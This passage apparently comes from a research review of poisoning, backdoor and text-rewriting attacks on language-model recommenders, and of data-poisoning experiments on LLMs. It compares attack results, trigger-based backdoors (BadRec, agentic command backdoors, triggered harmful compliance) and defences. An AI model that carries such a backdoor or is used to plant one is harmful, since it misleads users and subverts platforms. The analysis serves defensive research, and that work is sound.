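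Wang and colleagues also built a detector, RewriteDetection. It gives a language model the first part of a description and has it write the rest several times. Text written by a language model tends to resemble these continuations more closely than human writing does. The detector also checks whether the item is recommended unusually often with its actual wording compared with the regenerated wording. On the Beauty dataset, it flagged 93% of TextSimu's descriptions, and 95% of the descriptions it flagged were TextSimu's.

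Those figures appear to come from a test with equal numbers of normal and manipulated descriptions, which real catalogues don't have. The reported rates imply that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of normal descriptions. If one description in a thousand were manipulated, it would flag about 55 normal descriptions for each manipulated one. Honest sellers also use language models to write descriptions, so the first check might wrongly flag even more. The second check, on unusual exposure, seems more useful for deciding which items a person should review.

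### Why TextFooler both works and fails

The two papers seem to disagree about how well word swaps work. In Zhang and colleagues' test on fine-tuned Recformer, TextFooler raised the exposure of the Beauty targets from 0.432% to 1.886%. In Wang and colleagues' test, also on Recformer and Amazon beauty products, exposure under TextFooler reached only 0.12%. Wang and colleagues conclude that traditional text attacks fail because the recommender is largely insensitive to minor changes in wording.

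Their own table suggests a different explanation. Guided word edits reached 2.94% on Recformer, about 24 times as much as TextFooler on the same data and type of target. Both methods make small changes, but the guided version tries its edits on the recommender and keeps the successful ones. Wang and colleagues say their TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms, but don't mention testing whether the changes increase exposure. Zhang and colleagues' version did test for this. Small edits can therefore work if the attacker can check their effect on exposure.

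Oh and colleagues independently found the same pattern. They tuned three word-replacement attacks to fool a separate text classifier. On UniSRec, the targets' average rank was 552 with the original descriptions and between 547 and 554 with the edited ones. ATR-2FT, which was tuned on UniSRec itself, improved the average rank to 395. Finding words that matter to a language model for a different task is therefore not enough.

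The choice of targets explains some of the remaining gap. Zhang and colleagues picked items at random, so their targets started with about as much exposure as random lists would give them. Wang and colleagues picked unpopular items, which start further from making the recommendation list. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the 150 most and least popular Beauty items, TextFooler added 1.5 percentage points for the least popular and 2.4 for the most popular. Popularity alone therefore probably doesn't explain a hit ratio as low as 0.12%.

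The papers seem to disagree more than they otherwise would because they report their results differently. Zhang and colleagues emphasise relative gains, such as the 337% increase on Beauty, while Wang and colleagues give only the hit ratio after the attack. If the hit ratio for Wang and colleagues' targets started at 0.01%, reaching 0.12% would be a larger relative gain than the one on Beauty.

The studies also differ in timing, since Zhang and colleagues edited titles after the model was trained, while Wang and colleagues put the altered text into the training data. Retraining could weaken an edit, because the model may learn to associate the new wording with an item that customers didn't choose. It could also change the weights that the edit was designed to exploit. But Wang and colleagues used the same procedure for all their attacks, so timing can't explain why guided edits did so much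 better than TextFooler in their table.

A third experiment leaves some doubt. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* followed Zhang and colleagues' public code for its text attacks, but TextFooler lowered the targets' top-ten hit ratio on Beauty from 0.0105% to 0.0079%. The paper attacked SPRec, which generates item titles, and doesn't report how much feedback TextFooler received. The attack could have failed because of the recommender, the retraining or too little feedback. Running TextFooler on one model with and without feedback, before and after retraining, would separate these causes.

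### Adding fake users to edited text

An attacker can also combine the two methods. Wang and colleagues added random and bandwagon fake users to TextSimu on the Beauty data:

| Attack | MoRec | ZESRec | UniSRec | Recformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSimu alone | 2.81% | 3.15% | 5.11% | 7.42% |
| With random fake users | 3.37% | 4.41% | 7.91% | 9.89% |
| With bandwagon fake users | 3.13% | 4.11% | 7.22% | 9.95% |

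On Recformer, the fake users added about 2.5 percentage points, or some 350 people. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same two kinds of fake user hardly changed exposure on Recformer. The number of accounts per target may explain the difference, but so may the edited text. A small increase in score matters most when an item is already close to making a user's list, and TextSimu brings it closer for many users. If the edited text does explain the difference, an experiment that tests fake users only with the original text would underestimate their effect.

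Wang and colleagues don't report how many fake accounts this test used or what effect the same accounts had without TextSimu. We therefore can't tell whether the combination gained more than the sum of the two methods' separate gains, or how many fake accounts were needed for each extra user.

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks* studies an attacker with less information, who knows neither the recommender's model nor its instructions but sees a fifth of the real interactions and can make a limited number of queries. The attack, PUDA, uses a language model to propose instructions and to combine and vary the best ones, then selects one that reproduces users' observed choices well. The attacker trains a small stand-in model with that instruction and uses it to find titles that do well. The attacker then rewrites the target's title in their style and builds fake histories that pair the target with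 popular items while resembling real customers' choices.

The victim was SPRec's first training stage, run on a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA. The stand-in model was a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, so the attack didn't have to transfer between different backbones. The targets were the five least popular items, and there were 2% as many fake users as real ones. On Beauty, the top-ten hit ratio rose from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or to about 3.9 times its original value.

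The number of people behind these percentages is unclear because the paper treats the five targets as the only relevant items but doesn't state the hit ratio's denominator. If the ratio is the share of the 40,226 users whose list contains at least one target, the attacker's 805 fake accounts increased the audience from about 4 people to 16. If it is an average over the five targets, the targets appeared about 21 times before the attack and 81 times after it.

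The published numbers don't clearly fit either reading. Most of the Beauty hit ratios are multiples of about 0.004 percentage points, as they would be if the smallest possible change were one hit in 25,000. The researchers may have tested only some of the users, in which case the figures could represent about 3 hits before the attack and 10 after. Also, one of PUDA's rank-weighted scores is slightly higher than the corresponding hit ratio, which is impossible under the usual definitions. Under any of these readings, the attack reached very few people.

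Longer lists give a similar picture. The last column shows how often a single item would appear in random lists of 50.

| Dataset | Before attack | After PUDA | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.032% | 0.093% | 0.092% |
| Goodreads (books) | 0% | 0.066% | 1.23% |
| Steam (games) | 0.084% | 0.164% | 0.156% |

If the hit ratio is an average per target, PUDA raised very unpopular items to about chance level on two datasets and left them far below that level on the third. If the ratio instead counts lists that contain any of the five targets, random lists would score nearly five times higher than the last column suggests, and PUDA looks even weaker. On Goodreads, none of the targets reached a top-ten list, and inserting punctuation, with no fake users, did as well as PUDA in lists of 50.

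Random fake users added little to the older text attacks in this experiment. On Beauty, they raised DeepWordBug's top-50 hit ratio from 0.032% to 0.045%. On Goodreads, they lowered the hit ratio for two of the four text attacks. There were so few hits that these differences could easily be due to chance.

PUDA's rewrites are much harder to object to than TextSimu's. They stay close to the original meaning. In one Beauty example, PUDA changed "Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil" to a title that describes the pencil as waterproof and long-wearing and includes its weight. An honest seller might make the same improvements. If the added details are true, a platform would have trouble banning them, and customers might find the new title more useful.

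### Recommenders that use both text and IDs

None of these edits would directly change the output of a purely ID-based recommender, because it doesn't use item text. This follows from its design and isn't an experimental finding about robustness. Platforms also may not be choosing between purely ID-based and text-based recommenders, since many systems combine IDs with text or other content. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have successfully deployed semantic IDs as inputs to ranking systems, partly to help with new items.

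Oh and colleagues provide the closest evidence on mixed models. They say their recommenders score items using a learned item vector and a text vector. On Amazon books, they rewrote the descriptions of 1% of items without changing the trained model. The table shows the targets' average rank, where lower is better for the attacker. "Using a copy" means the attacker tuned the text on a stand-in trained to reproduce the recommender's scores.

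| Recommender | Original text | Rewritten with full access | Rewritten using a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 543 | 366 | 385 |
| UniSRec | 552 | 395 | 457 |
| AMR | 549 | 497 | 529 |
| FDSA | 550 | 515 | 540 |

Randomly chosen items in a catalogue of 10,000 should have an average rank near 5,000, so these ranks probably come from a smaller set of about 1,100 candidates. An improvement from 552 to 395 still leaves the average target well outside the top 20, but some targets did reach it. The targets' share of top-20 places rose from 8.8% to 18.0% on UniSRec and from 10.9% to 55.9% on HybridMF.

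FDSA changed least, which Oh and colleagues attribute to its heavy dependence on item IDs. HybridMF changed most, so giving a model item vectors doesn't protect it if text still has a large influence on the score. AMR's relative resistance may instead come from its training, which disturbs the item features so that the model learns to tolerate such changes. With full access, the attack improved the targets' average rank in AMR but didn't increase their share of the top 20.

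These tests used finished models, so they leave out what an item's own vector could do after retraining. The ridge model can show the likely effect. Suppose an item's score is $s + b$, where $s$ comes from its text and $b$ is a weight that belongs to that item alone. If $n$ honest records have an average outcome $\bar y$ and we hold the text weights fixed, training chooses $b = n(\bar y - s)/(n+\lambda)$. The item's score is then

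$$s + b = \frac{n\,\bar y + \lambda\, s}{n+\lambda}$$

If a seller's edit raises $s$ by $\delta$, the score immediately rises by $\delta$. After retraining, only $\lambda\delta/(n+\lambda)$ remains, because the item's own weight adjusts to fit what customers did. With $\lambda = 1$, an item keeps about 1% of the gain if it has 100 honest records, about 17% if it has five, and all of it if it has none.

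Combining text and IDs should therefore protect established items from text edits if the platform retrains often. New items have the weaknesses of both designs, because their scores depend entirely on text the seller writes and fake accounts can easily shift the items' own weights.

In recommenders that use semantic IDs, an edit to an item's text can affect recommendations only through the item's code. Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, found that alternative descriptions of an item changed its exact code in 38.4% of controlled cases, even though the new description still retrieved the right item first 99.57% of the time. Rewording can therefore change a code without changing the meaning much. A seller might search for wording that gives the product a code similar to a bestseller's, but an edit could also replace a code that real customers' histories support. Li didn't test attacks,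 so the results don't show which outcome is more likely. A platform could limit the risk by keeping an item's code fixed after listing, although the seller would still control the first description.

Text affects even a purely ID-based recommender indirectly, because customers read titles before they click and the recommender learns from the clicks. A misleading title that attracts real customers can therefore raise an item's exposure in either design. In a text-based model, the title can also change the item's score before anyone responds to it.

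Collaborative data may also help a platform repair a recommender's inputs. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) studies attacks that insert misleading items into a user's history when the model makes its recommendations. The defence measures how often items occur together in other users' histories, and how far apart. It deletes items that never occur with the rest of the user's history and replaces those that seldom do. It repeats this ten times, varying how many items it changes, and combines the resulting recommendations by vote.

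On data from the shopping site Taobao, the attack reduced P5's top-five hit ratio, a measure of accuracy, from 14.2% to 8.6%. The defence raised it to 11.2%, recovering nearly half of the loss. When a language model paraphrased the input instead of the defence being used, the ratio fell further, to 8.1%. This version of P5 identified items by number, and the paraphrasing model had no information about what the numbers meant. The defence also improved TALLRec, which uses titles.

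Ning and colleagues didn't test rewritten item text, and their attacker wanted to make recommendations worse, not to promote a product. But a platform could apply the same idea to descriptions. If a soap's description resembles those of luxury soaps but its buyers never buy luxury soaps, the platform has reason to give the description less weight. This check would work best for items with many honest customers, and new items would have little purchase data to check against. Fake accounts could also defeat it by buying the soap together with luxury products, so that the false description appears to match customers' behaviour.

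## Poisoned and noisy fine-tuning data in language-model recommenders

A language model already encodes a great deal about products and brands before a platform fine-tunes it on customers' histories, while an ID-based recommender starts with random weights. This prior knowledge could plausibly weaken the effect of false training records (dilution) or let a few of them have a larger effect (amplification).

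### Two arguments about pretraining

The argument for dilution is that a handful of false records should leave the model's predictions roughly unchanged. It rests on three premises: the pretrained model already gives reasonable answers about many items; fine-tuning changes its weights only slightly, because platforms use small steps, few passes over the data and often LoRA; and honest records mostly agree with the pretrained answers, while false ones contradict them.

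Each of these premises can fail. A language model's training text contains a lot about *The Godfather* but nothing about a garden hose that went on sale last week, and a seller has more reason to promote the hose. Small changes to the weights can also have large effects, since fine-tuning on sixteen records was enough to make TALLRec a passable film recommender. And an attacker can choose false records that fit the answers the pretrained model would already give, as Agent4SR does when it invents customers who would plausibly like the target item.

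The argument for amplification is based on those same sixteen records. Pretraining lets a model learn from very few examples, and training treats false examples like true ones. The model then applies what it learned to new items and wordings. A few false records should therefore do more damage than they would to a model that started from random weights. The premise that pretraining lets a model learn from so few examples is doubtful, though. If the sixteen records mostly taught TALLRec the form of the task, a false association with one obscure product might be no easier for it to learn than for a model that started from random weights.

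Under the ridge model, both arguments could be right about the same recommender. If no honest record bears on an association, $k$ false records move its score a fraction $k/(k+\lambda)$ of the way from the pretrained score to the score in those records, whatever the pretrained score is. A sensible pretrained score therefore doesn't dilute the false records by itself. For a given $k$, the fraction depends only on $\lambda$, the strength of the pull towards the pretrained weights, which pretraining plausibly makes small for some associations and large for others. With ten false records, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 cuts the fraction from 91% to 9%.

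Although a neural network has no separate penalty for each association, stopping training early has a similar effect because training changes the network's predictions faster in some directions than in others. If pretraining works this way, fake customers who buy a lavender soap with luxury soaps would shift the model faster than those who buy it with drill bits.

### A backdoor from 1% of the data

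BadRec, the attack in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, is the clearest demonstration that poisoned fine-tuning data can control a language-model recommender. The attacker adds a trigger to the titles of some items and has several fake users interact with them. The platform turns these interactions into fine-tuning records, and the model learns to favour titles that contain the trigger. The attacker can then change how the model responds to another item by adding the trigger to its title.

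The attack targeted TALLRec and LLaRA. LLaRA, like CoLLM, combines item titles with vectors from a conventional recommender. Poisoning a reported 1% of the training data was enough to implant the backdoor. For TALLRec the actual share was about 6%, because the model trained on only 16 examples and one was poisoned.

BadRec is evidence against the strong version of the dilution argument, which holds that pretraining and a large majority of honest records make a small amount of poison harmless. It is much weaker evidence for amplification. Honest titles don't contain the trigger, so honest records provide no direct evidence against it, just as real customers provide almost none against a rare pair of items. Both victim models started from pretrained weights, and a text-based recommender that started from random weights might learn the trigger just as easily.

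The attacker also needs to control both titles and accounts. This is realistic for a seller who can open fake accounts, but attackers in the fake-user experiments had less control.

The paper's defence, P-Scanner, also relies on pretraining. It trains a language model to recognise poisoned titles, and a second component generates many artificial triggers for that training. The defence probably works best when the trigger looks out of place. A trigger phrase that honest sellers also use would be harder to detect, but their records would then work against the poison.

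### Why random noise is a poor test

The evidence usually cited for dilution comes from tests with random noise. In *Hard vs. Noise*, Song, Chao and Liu (2025) added 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% noise to the training data, in the form of interactions that never happened, and left the test data unchanged. Their system, LLMHNI, was more accurate than the alternatives at every noise level and lost accuracy more slowly as noise increased. The test follows earlier work on RLMRec (2024), which aligns a conventional recommender's vectors with vectors from a language model.

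In both systems, the language model helps a conventional recommender and doesn't make the recommendations itself, so tests of them provide little evidence about what happens when someone fine-tunes a language model on false records. LLMHNI trains LightGCN, an ID-based model, and uses GPT-4o to check purchases that a trained recommender rates as unlikely and items that the recommender scores highly but the customer never chose. GPT-4o rates how well each item suits the customer, once from a description of the customer and once from other items the customer chose. LLMHNI keeps a purchase or adds an unchosen item only if both ratings are high, and it removes the other purchases it checked.

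Methods that don't use a language model can also clean such data. With no noise added to the Amazon books data, RLMRec raised LightGCN's recall in the top 20 from 14.2% to 16.0%. BOD, which learns a weight for each interaction without a language model, reached 17.9%, and LLMHNI reached 20.4%. BOD beat RLMRec on this measure in all six combinations of dataset and recommender that Song and colleagues tested.

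A bigger problem is that random noise doesn't favour any particular item. In a shop with 10,000 items and 100,000 honest interactions, 20% random noise adds 20,000 false records, or about two per item, which hardly changes how the items rank against one another. An attacker who adds 100 records, all for one target, gives that item about 50 times as many false records as the noise test did.

The directions in which false records change the model's weights also matter. If 100 records each move the weights by one unit, the total change is 100 units when they all move them in the same direction, but only about 10 when the directions are unrelated, because the changes mostly cancel out. This may be why, in Zhang and colleagues' AlignPoison experiments, random histories barely promoted the target unless they all placed the trigger immediately before the target.

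Wang and colleagues, in their survey of trustworthy recommendation, treat robustness to attacks and robustness to noise as separate properties. They explain that methods like RLMRec can suppress noise because aligning the recommender's vectors with a language model's discourages the recommender from learning patterns that appear only in the noisy interactions and make no sense given the items' meaning. Random purchases often form such patterns, but an attacker can choose purchases that make sense together.

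LLMHNI might help such an attacker. If the recommender already scores an item highly and GPT-4o rates it a good match, LLMHNI adds interactions that no customer made. A seller with a persuasive description could gain these interactions once fake accounts had raised the item's score far enough. Song and colleagues didn't test this.

### Using a language model to spot fake users

*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberate attacks. Its defence gives Llama2 the items in a user's history and prompts it to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. The defence converts the model's output into a vector instead of using the written answer, and trains a small detector to match it. The detector also uses the recommender's vectors and is trained on artificial bandwagon accounts equal in number to 10% of the real users.

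Each user $u$ has a running score $\xi_u$, which starts at $\hat\xi$. At each update, users whom the detector rates as more suspicious than average lose a point, and the others share those points equally. The user's weight in training is

$$w_u = \frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\hat\xi)}$$

where $\sigma$ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. Accounts that repeatedly look suspicious count for less and less, while a real customer whom the detector flags once can recover.

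The main experiments tested attacks on a text-based version of SASRec. The attacker controlled fake accounts equal to 1% of users and promoted five extremely unpopular items, which had no exposure before the attack. Unlike the random and bandwagon attacks, DP and Rev use optimisation. DP is the 2021 attack on neural recommenders, and Rev comes from *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*. The table shows the promoted items' average exposure in lists of 50 on Amazon video-game data.

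| Defence | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89% | 0.90% | 0.46% | 0.86% |
| StDenoise | 0.63% | 1.11% | 0.33% | 1.13% |
| CL4SRec | 0.75% | 1.17% | 0.53% | 1.24% |
| Llama2's output alone | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.43% |
| LoRec | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

StDenoise and CL4SRec are designed to resist noise, but in five of their eight tests the target got more exposure with them than with no defence. This is more direct evidence that resistance to noise doesn't also protect against attacks. CL4SRec did reduce exposure in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so its effect seems to depend on the attack and the setting.

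Accuracy, the usual measure in noise tests, was again a poor measure of poisoning. On a news dataset, the undefended model placed the correct next article in its top ten 11.29% of the time before any attack, and between 11.12% and 11.44% of the time after the random, bandwagon and DP attacks. The model would have looked robust in a noise test, although the attacks had raised the share of users shown the targets from zero to between 0.10% and 0.26%.

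LoRec reduced exposure by at least three-quarters in all of these tests, and it had little effect on accuracy in those for which Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy. It generally protected better with larger versions of Llama2. The language model's knowledge helped more against the DP attack than against bandwagon accounts, which the detector had already seen in training.

These results show that a language model can help identify suspicious accounts, but not that a recommender built on one resists poisoning. LoRec also protected an ID-based SASRec, reducing the bandwagon attack's exposure from 7.10% to 0.61% on Amazon arts and crafts data. Any platform that knows its items' titles could use this defence, whichever recommender it runs. However, the attackers did not try to evade LoRec. Its performance is unknown against fake histories written by a language model that Llama2 would not identify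 as suspicious.

### The same attacks on text and IDs

*LoRec* also contains a comparison close to the matched one missing from the fake-user experiments. Zhang and colleagues ran two of the attacks on undefended text-based and ID-based versions of SASRec. They wanted to show that their defence works in both settings and don't comment on the difference between the undefended models. The table gives the targets' average exposure in lists of 50.

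| Attack | Games, text | Games, IDs | Arts, text | Arts, IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 0.90% | 1.52% | 4.08% | 7.10% |
| DP | 0.46% | 0.28% | 1.98% | 1.71% |

With bandwagon accounts, the targets had about 40% less exposure on the text-based model than on the ID-based one, but with the DP attack they had more, on both datasets. The ridge model predicts the direction of the bandwagon result, but the difference is modest.

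Even these differences are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give a margin with each figure but don't define it. Three of the four differences between text and IDs are smaller than the combined spread of the two figures being compared, whether the margins are standard deviations or variances. They also don't identify the text encoder or say whether training changed it.

The choice of sequence model made a much larger difference. On the games data, the bandwagon attack reached 1.62% with GRU4Rec, which uses a recurrent network, and 0.23% with FMLPRec, which uses filters in place of attention. On arts and crafts, the range was 0.68% to 7.01%. A comparison between Recformer and SASRec could therefore show a large gap in robustness that is due to the sequence model rather than the use of text.

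The experiment also supports the suspicion that Recformer appeared immune because the fake accounts were spread too thinly. On the games data, with a model that represents items by text, about 615 fake accounts using simple bandwagon profiles were enough to raise five targets from no exposure to an average of about 550 customers each.

The DP attack did worse than random profiles on every text-based dataset, so optimising an attack doesn't always make it stronger. The optimisation has to suit the recommender, as it did in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, where the stand-in model came from the same family as the victim.

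None of this isolates the effect of pretraining. Switching SASRec from IDs to text makes items share weights, and it also brings in pretrained knowledge if the text encoder is a language model. Either change could alter the result.

### What pretraining does to repetition

The study that comes closest to testing the effect of pretraining used no poisoned data. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen-3.5-4B, to generate the code of a customer's next item. To see how often its recommendations repeat what earlier customers chose next, they found the 50 items that most often directly followed any item from each customer's history in the training data. They then measured what share of the model's top five recommendations came from those 50.

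On Amazon data for sports equipment, toys and beauty products, the share was higher for Qwen than for TIGER, which starts from random weights. On the sports data, Kim and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen with the same architecture and size but random starting weights. Its share was much lower than the pretrained version's and closer to TIGER's. In both versions, 99% of the generated codes belonged to real items, so the random version hadn't simply failed to learn the codes.

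Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Enlarging TIGER to 1.4 billion parameters or changing the size of Qwen had no clear effect on repetition. The pattern also appeared with LLaMA and Phi, two other families of language models, and persisted despite standard methods to limit overfitting.

This gives the amplification argument some support, because a model that relies more on direct successors might learn AlignPoison's false pairs more readily. But a platform also has a legitimate reason to keep the repetition. In five of six settings, Qwen's relative improvement over TIGER was larger for customers whose next item was in the set of 50 than for the rest.

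But the measure covers the most common successors, and a planted pair is rare. A model could often repeat popular sequences and still be slow to learn a new one from 19 fake accounts. The pretrained model could also make better use of the item titles in its input, while the randomly initialized version had to learn to interpret English from shopping histories. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining as the cause.

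TIGER is also the wrong baseline for comparing language-model recommenders with ID-based ones. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* found that SASRec, an ID-based model, generally beats TIGER on transitions seen in training, so a pretrained model that repeats those transitions more than TIGER does not necessarily repeat them more than SASRec.

Kim and colleagues also reduced the repetition by training the model to list each item's neighbours, both in purchase histories and in meaning, as well as to predict the next item. On the sports data, this improved accuracy by 50% for customers whose next item was outside the set and by 17% for the others. The extra training might weaken a planted pair, since the model would rely less on direct successors. But it might also spread the poison, because fake histories would change which items count as neighbours.

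### When the model already knows the data

Many recommendation experiments use MovieLens, and language models may have seen its ratings before any fine-tuning. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models from the LLaMA and OpenAI families had memorised one version, MovieLens-1M, and that models which had memorised more of it tended to recommend better. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) gives memorisation rates of 12.9% for LLaMA-3.1 405B and 80.8% for GPT-4.

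Memorisation could make poisoned data look less harmful than it is. Suppose a model can recall the correct answer for 13% of test cases whatever the fine-tuning data contains. If an attack reduces its accuracy on the remaining cases from 10% to 6%, a relative loss of 40%, its overall accuracy falls from 21.7% to 18.2%, a relative loss of only 16%.

The choice of target creates a similar problem. A model may have absorbed thousands of opinions about a famous film, so a few false records could have little effect. It has no such opinions about a new film to offset them. An experiment that attacks famous films would then show dilution, even though a seller could much more easily poison recommendations for a new product.

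Hu and colleagues' agent-based recommender, which they tested on MovieLens, was harder to attack when it used newer language models. Better safety training may explain this, but the newer models may also have memorised more about the films in MovieLens. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the attack with films released after the models were trained, or with invented titles and descriptions. Amazon's review data is also public, so tests on well-known products there need the same check.

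### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given the same poison to two recommenders that differ only in whether they start from pretrained or random weights. There also seems to be no poisoning test that changes only the model's size, or only whether the text encoder is frozen. The first comparison would take fairly little work, because Kim and colleagues have already trained both versions of a language model on the sports data, and AlignPoison's simplest attack needs no stand-in model.

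The two versions would have to be about equally accurate on clean data, because a model that has learned little about customers may also have learned little from the fakes. A third version could keep the pretrained weights but shuffle the titles among the items. If this version responded to poison like the ordinary pretrained model, the effect would come from something general about pretrained weights, such as how quickly they learn. If it responded more like the random version, the effect would more likely come from knowledge of the particular products.

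The researchers should vary both the number of fake histories per target and their share of the data. Outside recommendation, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poison samples needed barely depends on the amount of clean data. The tests should include well-known and new targets, and sensible and absurd trigger–target pairs. If the ridge illustration is right, pretraining would make the sensible pairs easier to plant and the absurd ones harder. Testing both frozen and trained encoders would also be useful, since an item's leverage can rise with the number of weights the platform trains.

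The test should also include good new products for comparison. Suppose a model with random weights needs 20 fake histories to promote a bad product, and 20 real ones to start recommending a good new product to the right people. If the pretrained model needs 60 of each, it is simply slower to learn, so it resists poison but also takes longer to respond to real customers. If it needs 60 fake histories but only 10 real ones, pretraining weakens the poison and speeds up learning from real customers, which a platform would want. If it needs five of each, pretraining helps honest sellers and attackers equally.

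## Poisoning experiments on language models in general

Researchers studying language models outside recommendation have held the amount of poison fixed while varying the amount of clean data, which recommender researchers have rarely done. Adding clean data usually made little difference to how well the poison worked, and in one set of experiments it made the poison more effective. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, so they are better evidence about promoting an item only when a trigger is present than about promoting it to everyone.

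### Count or share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Larger models generally trained on more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

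The same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The fine-tuning sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 records. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of poisoned records and $n$ is the size of the whole set. By this formula, reaching an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned records in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data similarly well. In another test, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records.

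Most of the clean data in the Llama test was unrelated to the planted behaviour. The only related clean records were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and there were always as many of these as poisoned records. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding ordinary instructions. In the ridge model, too, honest records dilute poison only if they share features with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when directly competing evidence grows a hundredfold.

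Other fine-tuning experiments also found that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the data, but the thresholds differ. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 poisoned records for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 records. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more complicated behaviour in a model that uses software tools. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned records determined whether the attack succeeded, and no attack succeeded with fewer than 750.

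The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every behaviour in pretraining either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, not the team that attacked AgentCF) tried to make models run a chosen command after a trigger. With 250 documents the attack never worked, and with 2,500 it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

Training settings also change how many poisoned records an attack needs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 90 at the lowest learning rate they tried and only 20 at a rate sixteen times as high. A platform that uses a low learning rate should therefore be harder to poison, but its model will also learn more slowly from customer data.

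### Whether larger models are easier to poison

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with mixed results, in which Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned three sizes of a model called Tk-Instruct. An attack meant to make the model mistake negative texts for positive ones succeeded 40% of the time with 770 million parameters and nearly always with 3 billion or 11 billion. But the largest version was the most resistant to an attack meant to make the model worse at other tasks.

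Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 records, up to 100 of them poisoned. One kind of poison taught the model to answer harmful requests, another to give hostile answers about one politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. In all three cases, larger models tended to learn more of the unwanted behaviour.

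After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for the first two kinds of poison but not for the third ($p = 0.129$). Only the third has a trigger, so the evidence is weakest for the behaviour most like conditional promotion. The hostile answers are closer to ordinary promotion or demotion, because they change how the model treats one subject in every prompt. One family, Gemma-2, probably showed the reverse trend, with larger versions learning less from the poison.

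Newer results mostly support the trend. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a reliable backdoor took 15 poisoned records in a 7-billion-parameter model and 23 in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) found that attacks on reasoning models succeeded more often as the models grew. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested poison meant to make three sizes of Gemma-3 favour particular public figures. The poison had an effect for more of the figures in the largest model, but its effects there were also noisier. By contrast, *The 'Sure' Trap* found about the same threshold for models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

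Hu and colleagues found the largest differences. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The table shows how often an ordinary-looking file path, used as the trigger, made the models produce the planted command after clean fine-tuning.

| Model size | At least once in 32 attempts | In a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
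| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

These are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. For the middle model, the figure for 32 attempts ranged from 24% to 84%.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that the trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example or because fine-tuning removes their safety training more easily. Only the first explanation would clearly apply to a recommender, since promoting a soap doesn't require the model to overcome a refusal. If it does apply, a larger recommender should learn faster from both fake and real customers.

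Model size is a poor substitute for the amount of pretraining, which Souly and colleagues tested more directly. They used three versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end. They trained each on the same poisoned text with the same learning rate, and all three learned to switch to German in response to an arbitrary phrase after about four batches. The additional pretraining therefore made this poison neither more nor less effective. But all three versions had already been trained on a great deal of text, so the test doesn't show how a model with random weights would respond. Switching languages also has little to do with what a model knows about products.

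### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poisoned records had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones. In one, 600 records showed a user called Michael asking for the name of a bird and receiving an obsolete name from an 1838 book. After training on these records alone, Qwen3-8B gave answers in a nineteenth-century style to 8.1% of unrelated questions that mentioned Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 records in which other users received current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other names.

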